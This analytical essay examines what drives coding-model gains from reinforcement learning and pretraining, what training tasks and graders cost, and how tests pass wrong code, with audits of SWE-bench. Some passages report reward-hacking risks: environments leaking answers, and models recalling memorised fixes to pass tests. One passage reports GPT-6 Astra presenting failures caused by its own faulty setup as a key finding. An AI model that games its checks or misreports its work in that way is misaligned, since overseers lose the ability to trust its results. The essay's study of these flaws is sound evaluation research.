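How close SWE-2 appears to the best models depends heavily on the test. On FrontierCode, it scored about 3 points below GPT-6 Astra. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Cognition listed 55.8% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra, both more than twice SWE-2's score. On that test, Cognition's extra RL closed only about a sixth of the gap between Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra.

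On some tests, the change from one Kimi model to the next also mattered more than Cognition's extra training. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long tasks written from scratch, SWE-1.7 scored 37.7%, while Kimi K3, the starting model for SWE-2, scored 68.5% before Cognition trained it further. Almost 31 of the 35 points that SWE-2 gained over SWE-1.7 were therefore already there in Kimi K3. But those points don't measure the gain from pretraining, because Kimi K3's developer had also used a great deal of RL.

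These runs measure how much one more round of RL adds after all other training. In the imaginary example, this corresponds to the 15 points that RL adds after mid-training. The result helps a company decide whether to train further, but it leaves out the gains from RL already used to train the starting model.

### What outsiders can infer about frontier models

All the experiments above compare a model before and after a known change. Nobody has published a comparable experiment on a leading model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so estimates of how much each training stage contributed to those models' gains rely on less direct evidence.

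OpenAI supplied some in November 2026, when it published figures on how well its successive base models predict unseen code. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, presented them. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. The measure is log-perplexity, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate it:

log-perplexity = −(1/n) Σᵢ log pᵢ

Here n is the number of tokens in the test text, pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to the correct token at position i, and log is the natural logarithm. Lower values are better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a log-perplexity of 0.69.

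According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a later model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The drop in log-perplexity from GPT-4 to the later model is almost twice the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The geometric mean of the probability assigned to the correct token was 37%, 40% and 47% respectively.

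These figures are strong evidence that pretraining was still improving and that RL didn't produce all the gains. OpenAI also reports that reasoning before answering doesn't lower the measure, so the measure doesn't just reflect a model's later training. The improvement became much steeper in 2026, which suggests that pretraining contributed more that year than in 2025. This is consistent with Karpathy's claim that RLVR drove most of the progress in 2025.

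As Raschka points out, log-perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, not whether the programs it writes solve their tasks. No known method converts a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 into points on SWE-bench. The fall also has no single cause. Larger models, more computation and better data could all have contributed, as could training text written by earlier RL-trained models.

Pachocki goes further and says that AI's other methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. This is close to the elicitation view, and he has access to the experiments that could test it. OpenAI hasn't published those experiments, though, so outsiders can't check the division of credit. They also can't check the log-perplexity figures, since only OpenAI can run its base models on the test code.

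Sudden changes in the pace of progress are another clue to where the gains come from. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses an index that combines many benchmarks and finds faster progress at the frontier from about April 2024. The change roughly coincides with a greater focus on RL and the rise of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, previewed in September 2024.

The timing fits the checkability view, but it doesn't establish the cause. The estimated change came several months before o1, although a date calculated from scattered model releases can easily be off by that much. OpenAI had also trained o1 with more RL than earlier models, and o1 reasoned for much longer before answering. Developers were improving their data in the same period. Each of these changes could make benchmark scores rise faster, and the scores alone can't show how much each one contributed.

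The cause of Anthropic's progress is open to similar disagreement. The company released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, shortly before Karpathy noticed a stark improvement in coding agents in December. Longer RL could explain the improvement, but so could a better pretrained model or distillation from a larger model that Anthropic hadn't released. Epoch AI's data also include Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 from the same few weeks, so Karpathy's impression of agents in general can't be attributed to one company.

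A later case shows how distillation could go unnoticed in a steady trend. In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview appeared to put Anthropic well ahead of its earlier pace, but the company's next model, Claude Opus 4.7, returned to the earlier trend. A comment on the LessWrong post *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Anthropic's figures. The company's best models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year on its capability index, and Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above that trend, which is less than a month of progress at that rate.

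Mythos Preview may have done little to speed up Anthropic's other models. But a commenter suggests that if Anthropic distilled Opus 4.7 from Mythos Preview, the larger model might have kept the trend going. There is no direct evidence that Anthropic did this. Both explanations fit the same point on the graph, but distillation matters much more in the second.

### How pretraining changes the return on reinforcement learning

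Researchers can vary both pretraining and post-training and measure how they interact, rather than dividing credit between them after the fact. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, did this with chess because the full set of experiments would cost too much on large language models. They pretrained small models on human games, used supervised fine-tuning to teach them to write out possible continuations, and then trained them with reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if every move in its solution was correct.

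The results fit a formula, which is a joint scaling law for the two stages:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

R is the share of puzzles the model solves on its first attempt after RL. L is its pretraining loss, the same kind of measure as OpenAI's log-perplexity. N is the number of parameters in the model, T is the number of pretraining tokens, C is the computation used for RL, and C₀ is a fixed reference amount of that computation. The first term, f(L), is the value of R when C equals C₀, and it rises as the pretraining loss falls. The second term is the effect of using more or less computation than C₀, and g is the gain in R from each tenfold increase.

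Pretraining therefore raises the score a model reaches with a given amount of RL, and it also makes further RL more productive, since g grows with the number of pretraining tokens. In the experiments, the models' ranking by pretraining loss predicted their ranking after RL, with an absolute correlation of up to 0.99. The correlation between pretraining tokens and g was weaker, at 0.84.

Because the second term is a product, no single percentage can describe RL's contribution. If g is 2 points for a lightly pretrained model and 5 for a well-pretrained one, ten times as much RL adds 3 more points to the well-pretrained model. Those 3 points come from combining better pretraining with more RL, so they can't be credited to either stage alone.

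The best division of the budget also changes as the budget grows. For the smallest model in the main experiments, with 20 million parameters, RL's share of the computation along the best-performing path rose from 5% to 32%. Shen and colleagues used their formula to estimate a best share of about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters and 28% for one with 680 million. While a model is weak, computation improves it more through pretraining than through RL, but RL's best share increases once pretraining brings smaller improvements.

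This holds for success on the first attempt. When models had 16 attempts at each puzzle, RL helped the larger models very little, and more pretraining was often the better use of computation. The pass@k studies of mathematics found a similar difference between one attempt and many.

Chess has exact rules and a small set of possible moves, and these models were tiny by current standards. Shen and colleagues also tested a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, using versions pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens. Again, versions with lower pretraining loss improved faster during RL and scored higher after it. They did not run this test on code. If the pattern holds for large coding models, OpenAI's falling log-perplexity would have made its RL more productive as well as raising the starting point, and some of the gain would come from the two stages in combination.

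## What execution rewards cost compared with human and model judgment

Better pretraining makes reinforcement learning (RL) more productive, but developers still have to pay for the RL. According to the checkability view, execution rewards produce more improvement per dollar than human or model judgment. Running a test costs very little, but developers also pay to build the task, generate the attempts and replace groups of attempts that give no signal.

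### The cost of one useful comparison

GRPO learns only from groups that contain both passes and failures. The average cost of one such group is

C = (B/u + n(g + v)) / q

B is the cost of building the task, and u is the number of times the trainer uses it. Each use involves a group of n attempts, which cost g to generate and v to check. q is the chance that a group contains both passes and failures, so dividing by q adds the cost of the discarded groups to that of the useful ones.

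Suppose a task costs $1,000 to build and the trainer uses it five times, each time generating 64 attempts that cost $1.50 each and almost nothing to check. Each group of attempts then costs $296, made up of $200 for its share of the task and $96 for generation. If the model succeeds half the time, nearly every group is useful. If it succeeds 2% of the time, some groups fail completely, which raises the average cost per useful group to about $410.

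With only eight attempts per group, a useful comparison at that success rate costs about $1,400. Groups this small cost less to generate, but about six in seven contain no success, and each of those still uses up $200 worth of the task. If the task were free, a useful comparison would cost about $80 with the smaller group and $130 with the larger one. Developers who pay a lot for tasks therefore have a reason to sample more attempts at each one. The formula counts all mixed groups equally, though evenly split groups give a stronger signal.

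### What a single verdict costs

Li and colleagues' training run on short puzzles needed 786,432 verdicts, one for each program. The table below estimates what those verdicts would cost from different graders, using a price of $15 per million tokens for an LLM judge. The wages come from *揭秘Mercor* (周, 2026), a profile of Mercor, which recruits professionals to write tasks and grade answers for AI labs. Mercor advertised $70 to $80 an hour for bilingual legal experts. Contractors on a general project told Forbes they earned $21 an hour and were then offered $16 on another, though Mercor disputed the report.

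| Grader | Assumed work per program | Cost per verdict | Cost of the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | 10 seconds on a processor core at 5 cents an hour | 0.014 cents | about $110 |
| LLM judge | 2,000 tokens | 3 cents | about $24,000 |
| General contractor | 5 minutes | $1.33–$1.75 | $1.0–1.4 million |
| Expert | 15 minutes | $17.50–$20 | $14–16 million |

The labor costs include only wages. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, so a lab would pay roughly 50% more than the wages. In practice, developers who use human preferences avoid most of this cost by collecting fewer labels, training a reward model to predict them, and using that model to score the remaining attempts.

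The graders also differ in other ways:

| Grader | Delay | Consistency | How many at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | seconds for a puzzle, sometimes much longer for a repository | same result each time, unless a test is unreliable | thousands, given enough sandboxes |
| LLM judge | seconds to minutes | can change its verdict on the same answer | thousands, given enough computing power |
| Human preference labels | minutes, after recruitment | varies between people | tens of thousands of people at a large firm |
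| Expert review | minutes to hours, after recruitment | varies less with a detailed rubric | few, in specialized fields |

Delay matters because each training step has to wait for the scores. Even with 1,024 people ready to grade one program each, five minutes of grading per step would add 64 hours to the 768-step run, while ten-second tests would add about two hours. Mercor has more than 30,000 active contractors in a typical week, but the legal experts it advertised for had to pass two AI interviews and a paid trial first.

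On long agent tasks, the price advantage of tests over LLM judges matters much less. At $15 per million tokens, an attempt of 100,000 tokens costs $1.50 to generate. A judge that reads only the final edit might add a few cents, and even one that reads the whole attempt at the same rate would only double the cost. The judge's accuracy matters more. According to 周, Mercor told TIME that AI graders agreed with human reviewers 89% of the time on its APEX benchmark, where experts write the rubrics.

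### How much it costs to generate the attempts

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated this cost for a leading model. Their company, Mechanize, sells RL tasks, and the essay argues that labs should pay more for them. They used the price of xAI's Grok 4, $15 per million output tokens, because a lab could sell the same computing time to customers. In their experience, attempts at the most advanced RL tasks already averaged about 100,000 tokens. Transcripts were growing about fivefold a year, so they assumed 500,000 tokens a year later. With 64 attempts at a task, the cost is

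500,000 × 64 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480

Labs reuse tasks in later research and production runs, and a task used five times takes $2,400 of computation in total. Erdil and colleagues argue that it makes little sense to spend that much on computation and only $100 on the task itself. They predicted that within about a year labs would pay a few thousand dollars per task.

In *OriGent*, Cui, Zhou and Zhuo (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to repair bugs in chip designs and related software. After training, the model's attempts on a separate benchmark averaged 182,300 output tokens.

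| Calculation, at $15 per million tokens | Tokens per attempt | Attempts | One use | Five uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanize, 2025 length | 100,000 | 64 | $96 | $480 |
| Mechanize, forecast length | 500,000 | 64 | $480 | $2,400 |
| OriGent's length | 182,300 | 64 | $175 | $875 |
| OriGent's length and group size | 182,300 | 8 | $22 | $109 |

The cost is proportional to the token price, so at $5 per million tokens every result would be a third as large. Prices vary widely between models, and the 35-billion-parameter model should be much cheaper to run than a leading one. The cost of running agents has also been falling. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold, so the same amount of computing could do about 1.8 times as much agent work.

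Cui and colleagues also measured the computation for their RL run, which took about 23,600 hours on H100 graphics processors (GPUs). The run produced 3,264 useful groups of eight attempts, so each group took about 7.2 GPU-hours, or about $22 at an illustrative $3 per GPU-hour. The $22 includes checking, discarded groups and model updates, but not the cost of building the tasks.

Mechanize's forecast was therefore too high for this kind of training, but it may be closer for leading labs, which train larger models and may use longer tasks. If each attempt took a million tokens, as Ord assumes, each use would cost $960. The $15 price also includes the seller's profit, which a lab gives up only if it could have sold the computing time to a customer.

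RL can make attempts more expensive by making outputs longer. Cui and colleagues' reward had no length penalty, and average output per task rose from 83,200 tokens before RL to 182,300 after. The trained model's failed attempts averaged 297,600 tokens.

Discarding groups increased the number of attempts by about half. In a typical update, Cui and colleagues kept 64 groups and discarded about 34. The model had succeeded on every attempt in 21 of the discarded groups and failed every attempt in five, and technical faults had spoiled the other eight. The researchers would have discarded more if they hadn't already screened 8,199 tasks and kept only 2,163. The screening took up to four attempts per task, or at most about 33,000 in all, compared with roughly 40,000 completed attempts in training.

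### The price and supply of tasks

Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000. They mentioned $20,000 for especially complex software tasks, but such prices are rare. Exclusive rights cost about four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. Erdil and colleagues' forecast of a few thousand dollars per task was above the usual range, but exclusive tasks could cost that much.

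Much of the price is for skilled labor. To build one fault-finding task in APEX-SWE, a benchmark that Mercor made with Cognition, an engineer writes 500 to 1,000 lines of ordinary system logs and hides 10 to 20 lines of symptoms among them. The engineer also sets up chat records, monitoring software, a sandbox and a reference fix.

Quality control limits supply more than a shortage of experts does. Barber and Denain's interviewees found it hard to manage a growing workforce and to make sure contractors weren't using language models to do the work. One founder said that only the difficulty of making enough good tasks was holding back revenue. Buyers also want tasks of suitable difficulty. Several interviewees asked for a success rate of at least 2 to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. A better model therefore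 shortens a task's useful life, which raises B/u in the formula.

Suppliers in China have similar problems. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), from the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, reported prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for a record of a user's actions and about 10,000 yuan (roughly $1,400) for a complete record of work. The same site's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) describes a 5-million-yuan order that passed through so many subcontractors that the final price was only 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. Specialists had carefully labeled the first 5% of the data, and the rest was padding. Buyers now check whether each supplier's data improves a model, which adds extra training runs to the cost of quality control, and they blacklist suppliers whose data doesn't help.

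Total spending is large but hard to separate by type of data. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments in the year from September 2025, and compare this with the roughly $19 billion projected for OpenAI's research computing in 2026. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 91% of it from developers of foundation models, but that covers many kinds of expert work. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* repeats a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data firms, which covers much more than RL environments. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, puts labs' total spending on environments at billions of dollars a year.

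A few thousand tasks can noticeably improve a model. EconoTimes reports that Mercor's specialists prepared 1,928 tasks to train a large Qwen model, whose first-attempt score on 480 separate tasks rose from 16.1% to 27.3%. At the usual prices, those tasks would cost between $0.4 million and $3.9 million. Mercor reported the result itself and sells this kind of work.

### Making tasks in bulk

Developers can avoid most of the manual work by converting existing software projects into tasks. In the SWE-rebench pipeline that Kourabi and Patel describe, a language model reads a project's setup files and writes instructions for installing it and running its tests. The pipeline then runs the tests from a past pull request before and after applying the human repair. It keeps the task only if the repair makes at least one failing test pass and breaks none that passed before.

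More than half of the pull requests that Cui and colleagues considered came without tests, so they had AI agents write the tests. One task came from LUNA, a project for building USB devices. A component was supposed to send data starting from a chosen position, but it always started from the first byte. In the new test, the text is "HELLO, WORLD" and the starting position is 2, so the first byte sent should be L, but the old code sends H. A second test checks that starting from position 0 still works. The agents also write the task description, and a separate agent reviews it for missing requirements and hints about the solution. The reviewer revised 51.7% of the descriptions.

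Cui and colleagues built 18,257 working tasks from 257,099 pull requests. They saved effort by grouping similar tasks, with an average of 120 per group, and preparing the compilers and libraries once for each group. They also used a stronger model's successful attempts at some of the tasks as examples for supervised fine-tuning, so the work of building tasks supported another training stage besides RL.

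SWE-smith instead takes a working project and adds a bug. Kourabi and Patel list its four methods:

- A language model introduces a subtle mistake into a working function.
- A program makes a mechanical change, such as swapping the two branches of an if/else statement or removing a loop.
- A language model undoes a real pull request in the current code.
- The pipeline combines several single-function bugs into a harder task across several files.

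An artificial bug can be used as a task if it breaks at least one existing test. This produces many tasks from one project without requiring a past repair for each. But artificial bugs may be less like the mistakes programmers make, and code without tests can't supply tasks.

A third approach doesn't need an existing project. In *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 artificial environments for everyday activities, with an average of 35 tools each. These environments can cover activities for which no public code exists, but they depend more on what the generating model has learned about how the world works.

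Bulk methods have made tasks plentiful. Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL* describes a collection of about 365,000 open tasks, including roughly 198,000 in software engineering. The company, which sells sandbox and training services, also tested several of the source collections by running the code with and without each reference repair, checking that the repaired version passed and the unrepaired one failed.

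| Collection | Original tasks | Tasks kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-rebench V2 | 32,079 | 6,275 | 20% |
| Multi-SWE | 4,703 | 2,232 | 47% |
| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 17,202 | 85% |
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 4,522 | 99% |

Common faults included broken installations, tests that needed the internet and tasks whose tests passed without any change to the code. SWE-rebench V2 lost some tasks because it dropped whole programming languages where setup failed widely, so some of those tasks may have been sound.

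These checks still miss some problems. A test may accept only the original programmer's solution, or the sandbox may contain clues to the answer. In *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, CMLKevin and Sun (2026) say that two-thirds of the environments released with Xiaomi's MiMo v2.6 leaked information through their version history. They plan to offer audits for such faults. Cui and colleagues removed the version history from their tasks to prevent such leaks.

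Their results are good evidence that automatically built tasks can work. The model's score on 417 hardware repairs rose from 40.8% to 66.8% after supervised fine-tuning and to 74.2% after RL. At least for smaller models, this counts against Mechanize's claim that useful training will increasingly require handmade tasks. Leading models may need harder tasks, since Claude Opus 5.5 already solved 99.0% of the same benchmark.

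### Running thousands of sandboxes

Each task needs an image, which is a stored copy of the project and its software that a sandbox can start from. Building images during training would delay every attempt, so developers prepare them in advance. Prime Intellect stores about 135,000 images close to its sandboxes. It found that a thousand simultaneous attempts would otherwise immediately exceed the download limits of Docker Hub, the usual public source.

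Running the tests can be slow too. Prime Intellect made a faster version of SWE-bench Verified by removing the 32 slowest tasks. For hardware repairs, which may require a detailed simulation of a chip, Cui and colleagues allowed up to three hours for each attempt and another hour to check it.

An unreliable test, which sometimes fails on correct code, does damage out of proportion to its failure rate. If a model solves a task correctly in all eight attempts but the test wrongly fails 5% of the time, there is a 34% chance that at least one attempt appears to fail. The trainer would normally discard a group with eight passes, but a false failure makes it keep the group as a useful comparison. If only one attempt appears to fail, standard GRPO gives it an advantage of −2.65, which pushes the model strongly away from a correct solution. Prime Intellect therefore retries the reference repair up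 to ten times to identify unreliable tests.

Idle processors are another expense. While an agent compiles code or runs a simulation, the GPU has nothing to generate for that attempt. Trainers therefore run many attempts at once. Cui and colleagues used 256 sandboxes with 64 GPUs. In their synchronous method, however, the next update can't begin until enough groups are complete, so a few slow attempts can leave much of the hardware idle. An update took 7.2 hours on average, with 85% of that time spent on attempts and checking and 12.4% on adjusting the model's weights.

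Asynchronous training reduces waiting by starting new attempts while others are still running. Some attempts then come from an older version of the model, so the trainer has to correct for the difference or limit how old that version can be.

### How far "cheap and automatic" holds

Tests cost far less than human grading. In the puzzle example, they cost about one ten-thousandth as much as general contractors hired to grade, and only tests or a learned judge could keep up with training. Tests have a much smaller cost advantage over LLM judges on long tasks, because generating the attempts costs far more than either kind of check. For those tasks, the case for execution rewards depends mainly on tests being more accurate.

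Running the tests is automatic, and building tasks from public code is increasingly so. The hard, carefully checked tasks that leading labs buy are the least automated, because skilled people still have to make them. But developers can reuse each task for thousands of attempts, whereas human grading requires new work for every attempt.

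## When passing the tests does not mean the code is right

Tests make code easy to grade, but they are only useful as a reward if their results are usually right. Tests can pass a wrong program (a false pass) or fail a correct one (a false failure). Both errors occur even when a model isn't trying to exploit the grader, and deliberate exploitation adds more false passes.

### How small error rates add up

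Suppose a set of tests accepts 10% of wrong solutions and rejects 5% of correct ones. If a model makes 1,000 attempts at a task and 200 are correct, the tests pass 190 of the 200 correct programs and 80 of the 800 wrong ones, so about 30% of the passes are wrong. If only 20 attempts are correct, the tests pass 19 correct programs and 98 wrong ones, so 84% of the passes are wrong.

If s is the true success rate, a the share of wrong programs that pass and b the share of correct programs that fail, then

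share of passes that are wrong = a(1 − s) / (a(1 − s) + (1 − b)s)

| True success rate | Measured success rate | Share of passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11.7% | 84% |
| 20% | 27% | 30% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 10% |
| 80% | 78% | 3% |

Weak tests therefore do the most harm on the hardest tasks, where almost every program the model writes is wrong. On easy tasks, where the true success rate is above two thirds, false failures outnumber false passes, so the score is too low.

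With these error rates, the measured score is 10% plus 0.85 times the true success rate, so a true improvement of ten points shows up as 8.5. Constant error rates can't create a steep rise in scores, and they make a real one look smaller. Bad tests could explain much of the improvement recorded since 2024 only if their errors increasingly favored models. That could happen if newer models' mistakes are harder for tests to catch, or if the models have learned what particular tests require.

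False passes can make RL reinforce wrong programs in groups of attempts that would otherwise provide no training signal. If the true success rate is 2% and the model makes eight attempts, there is a 63% chance that at least one program passes but only a 14% chance that at least one is correct. In about three quarters of the groups with a pass, RL would therefore reinforce only wrong programs.

Tests that accept wrong programs do more damage when their errors follow a pattern. If the errors were random, correct programs would still earn more reward on average, so training would be slower and noisier but would still move the model toward correct code. But a test suite that omits a certain kind of input accepts every program that fails only on that kind of input, so RL repeatedly rewards the same mistake.

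### Where wrong verdicts come from

The simplest cause of false passes is testing too few inputs. The fix for Django's username bug changes two validators. If only one were tested with the bad username, an edit that left the other broken would still pass. The EvalPlus project showed this with short programs in 2023. It gave the HumanEval problems about 80 times as many tests, which exposed many wrong programs that had passed the original tests.

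False failures often come from tests that accept only one implementation. OpenAI gives an example from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Its diagram generator ignored type hints, which specify what kind of value a variable holds. The human-written fix added a function, `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name. The task description doesn't mention this function, so a model that fixes the problem without creating a function of that name fails before the tests check any behavior.

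Other tests require work that the description leaves out. One task from the mathematics library SymPy is based on a pull request that fixed three problems with the same function. The description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three. Models often fixed the described problem but failed on the other two.

Some tests also give different results on different runs or computers. A change of operating system or Python version can make a correct program fail. Running the reference repair several times, as Prime Intellect does, catches many of these tests, but it can't catch a stable test that accepts only the reference repair.

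These faults are common because programmers wrote the tests for another purpose. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that a pull request often follows a long discussion between the contributor and the project's maintainers. Its tests confirm that one particular change works and weren't meant to define every acceptable solution for someone who has read only the original bug report.

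### Audits of SWE-bench and its successor

In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove such faults by having three experts review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems. It then selected 500 of them for SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI later estimated that only 5% to 10% of those 500 were still flawed.

OpenAI's 2026 audit covered the 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests enforced details of one implementation, in 18.8% they checked for features missing from the description, and another 5.1% had other faults. The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, well above Epoch AI's estimate, even though OpenAI didn't check the other 362 tasks.

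The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks on which a strong model often failed. Those tasks are useful for finding correct code that the tests reject, but wrong code that the tests accept is more likely to turn up among the tasks that models appear to solve.

OpenAI also found that leaked answers can help a model pass tests that wrongly reject correct code. A test that requires a function name the task never mentions should stop every model, but a model that has seen the human-written fix may know the name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the release of Django 4.1.

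OpenAI looked for such memorization more widely by having GPT-5 question three models for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks or their fixes. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the fix for the Django username bug, including the replacement of `$` with `\Z`, when the prompt identified the task only by its number. A pass on that task is therefore weak evidence that the model could have found the bug by itself.

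OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks, 731 of them public. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. When OpenAI audited this benchmark too, an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated them, with a researcher making the final decision, and five engineers separately reviewed each one. The agent-assisted review classified 200 tasks as broken, and the engineers classified 249 as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

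If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those may be false passes. The engineers named tests that check too little as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agent-assisted review put the share at only 4.1%, which suggests that automatic audits miss many false passes.

OpenAI sells coding models, so it benefits from showing that flaws in the benchmark caused some of their failures. But it also found leaked answers and weak tests, which cast doubt on its models' successes.

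### What maintainers would accept

A maintainer who reviews a pull request judges whether the change belongs in the project, not only whether its output is correct. The research nonprofit METR compared this standard with the tests in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 changes that five AI models wrote for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers didn't know whether a change came from a person or a model.

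METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged, and they accepted only 68% of them. To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose changes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. The adjusted scores were still about 24 percentage points lower than the models' test scores. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

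Some changes in that half were false passes in the strict sense, meaning they failed to fix the reported problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Anthropic's models improved at different things over time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found that more of its passing changes didn't work properly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality.

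The measurement view also depends on evidence about pace, which is much weaker in this study. Maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR counted only models that were the best at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, so it could easily be due to chance.

The study made the models look worse than they would in practice by giving the agents one attempt and no chance to respond to a reviewer, as a human contributor could. It also made them look better, because METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, and real projects often require contributors to include tests. The human repairs changed only about 17 lines on average, so the study shows little about large changes, where design matters more. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

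### Qualities that tests rarely measure

A program can give the right output for every tested input and still be hard to read or change. Barber and Denain quote a researcher at a smaller AI lab who said that many solutions may pass the unit tests, but some have "better trade-offs in terms of your engineering design decisions." For example, one program may run faster while another uses less memory. Which is better depends on how people will use the program, but both earn the same reward if they pass the tests.

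Security is difficult to test because attackers look for inputs the programmer didn't consider. A bug in Django could have let someone register a username that looked identical to another person's, and no test checked for it until someone noticed the problem.

Tests also can't show whether the programmer understood what the user wanted. Epoch AI graded models by hand on a wider range of work, using its own tasks. In the first round, six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI would apply to an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

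In one failure, working software led to a bad conclusion. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The experiment would have passed a test that checked only whether it ran and produced results. Hong and colleagues found that models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, including coding and data analysis, than on tasks that require judgment.

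Hong (2026) reported in November, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, that none of six models met the employee standard, meaning what an employer expects from a person. Even the two models that led Epoch AI's index of benchmarks fell short of it.

The test covers few tasks from a single employer, and most are research work rather than software development. It also understates progress in one respect, because dropping tasks once models can do them keeps the average down. Epoch AI removed a task of making basic charts because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work.

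### From written code to released software

If passing code still needs careful human review, faster coding should increase finished software much less than it increases the amount of code written. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured this for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, then compared how their output changed. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

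| Measure of output | Output after adoption, as a multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They model each stage of development as a combination of code from the previous stage, X, and human effort, H. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. If both inputs have equal weight, the output of one stage is

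Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%.

In data from four app stores and software download sites, the number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them, and the data can't separate these explanations.

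The gap is consistent with the measurement view, but it doesn't measure false passes, since a team may also hold back correct code because nobody needs the feature yet. Demirer and colleagues judge quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads, and their data leave out companies' internal software. Quartz (2026) adds that code written today may ship weeks or months later, and that agents able to work alone became widely available only in mid-2025. Part of the gap could therefore close with time.

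METR's trial in early 2025 is an older example of the same problem. Experienced open-source developers thought AI had made them 20% faster, but they took 19% longer when using it. The best models at the time could already solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified. METR later found some signs of a speedup with newer tools but considered the evidence unreliable.

### Grading quality directly

Human judgment isn't a perfect standard either. In METR's study, maintainers rejected about 15 of the 47 human repairs that their own projects had merged. With so few repairs, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be between 55% and 81%, and METR didn't include this uncertainty in its results. The reviewers judged about 85% of the human repairs to be at least 80% of the way to acceptable, so they sometimes disagree about details more than substance. But the gap remained when METR counted every AI change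 that met this lower standard, so strictness about details doesn't fully explain it.

Newer benchmarks include maintainers' standards in the grade. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes 150 tasks that more than 20 maintainers built from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each. Besides running hidden tests, the grader checks whether a change stays within the relevant files and follows the project's style rules. It also runs the model's own tests on the original code, where they should fail if they detect the problem. A language model judges qualities such as readability. Any fault that would make the maintainer refuse the change reduces the score to zero.

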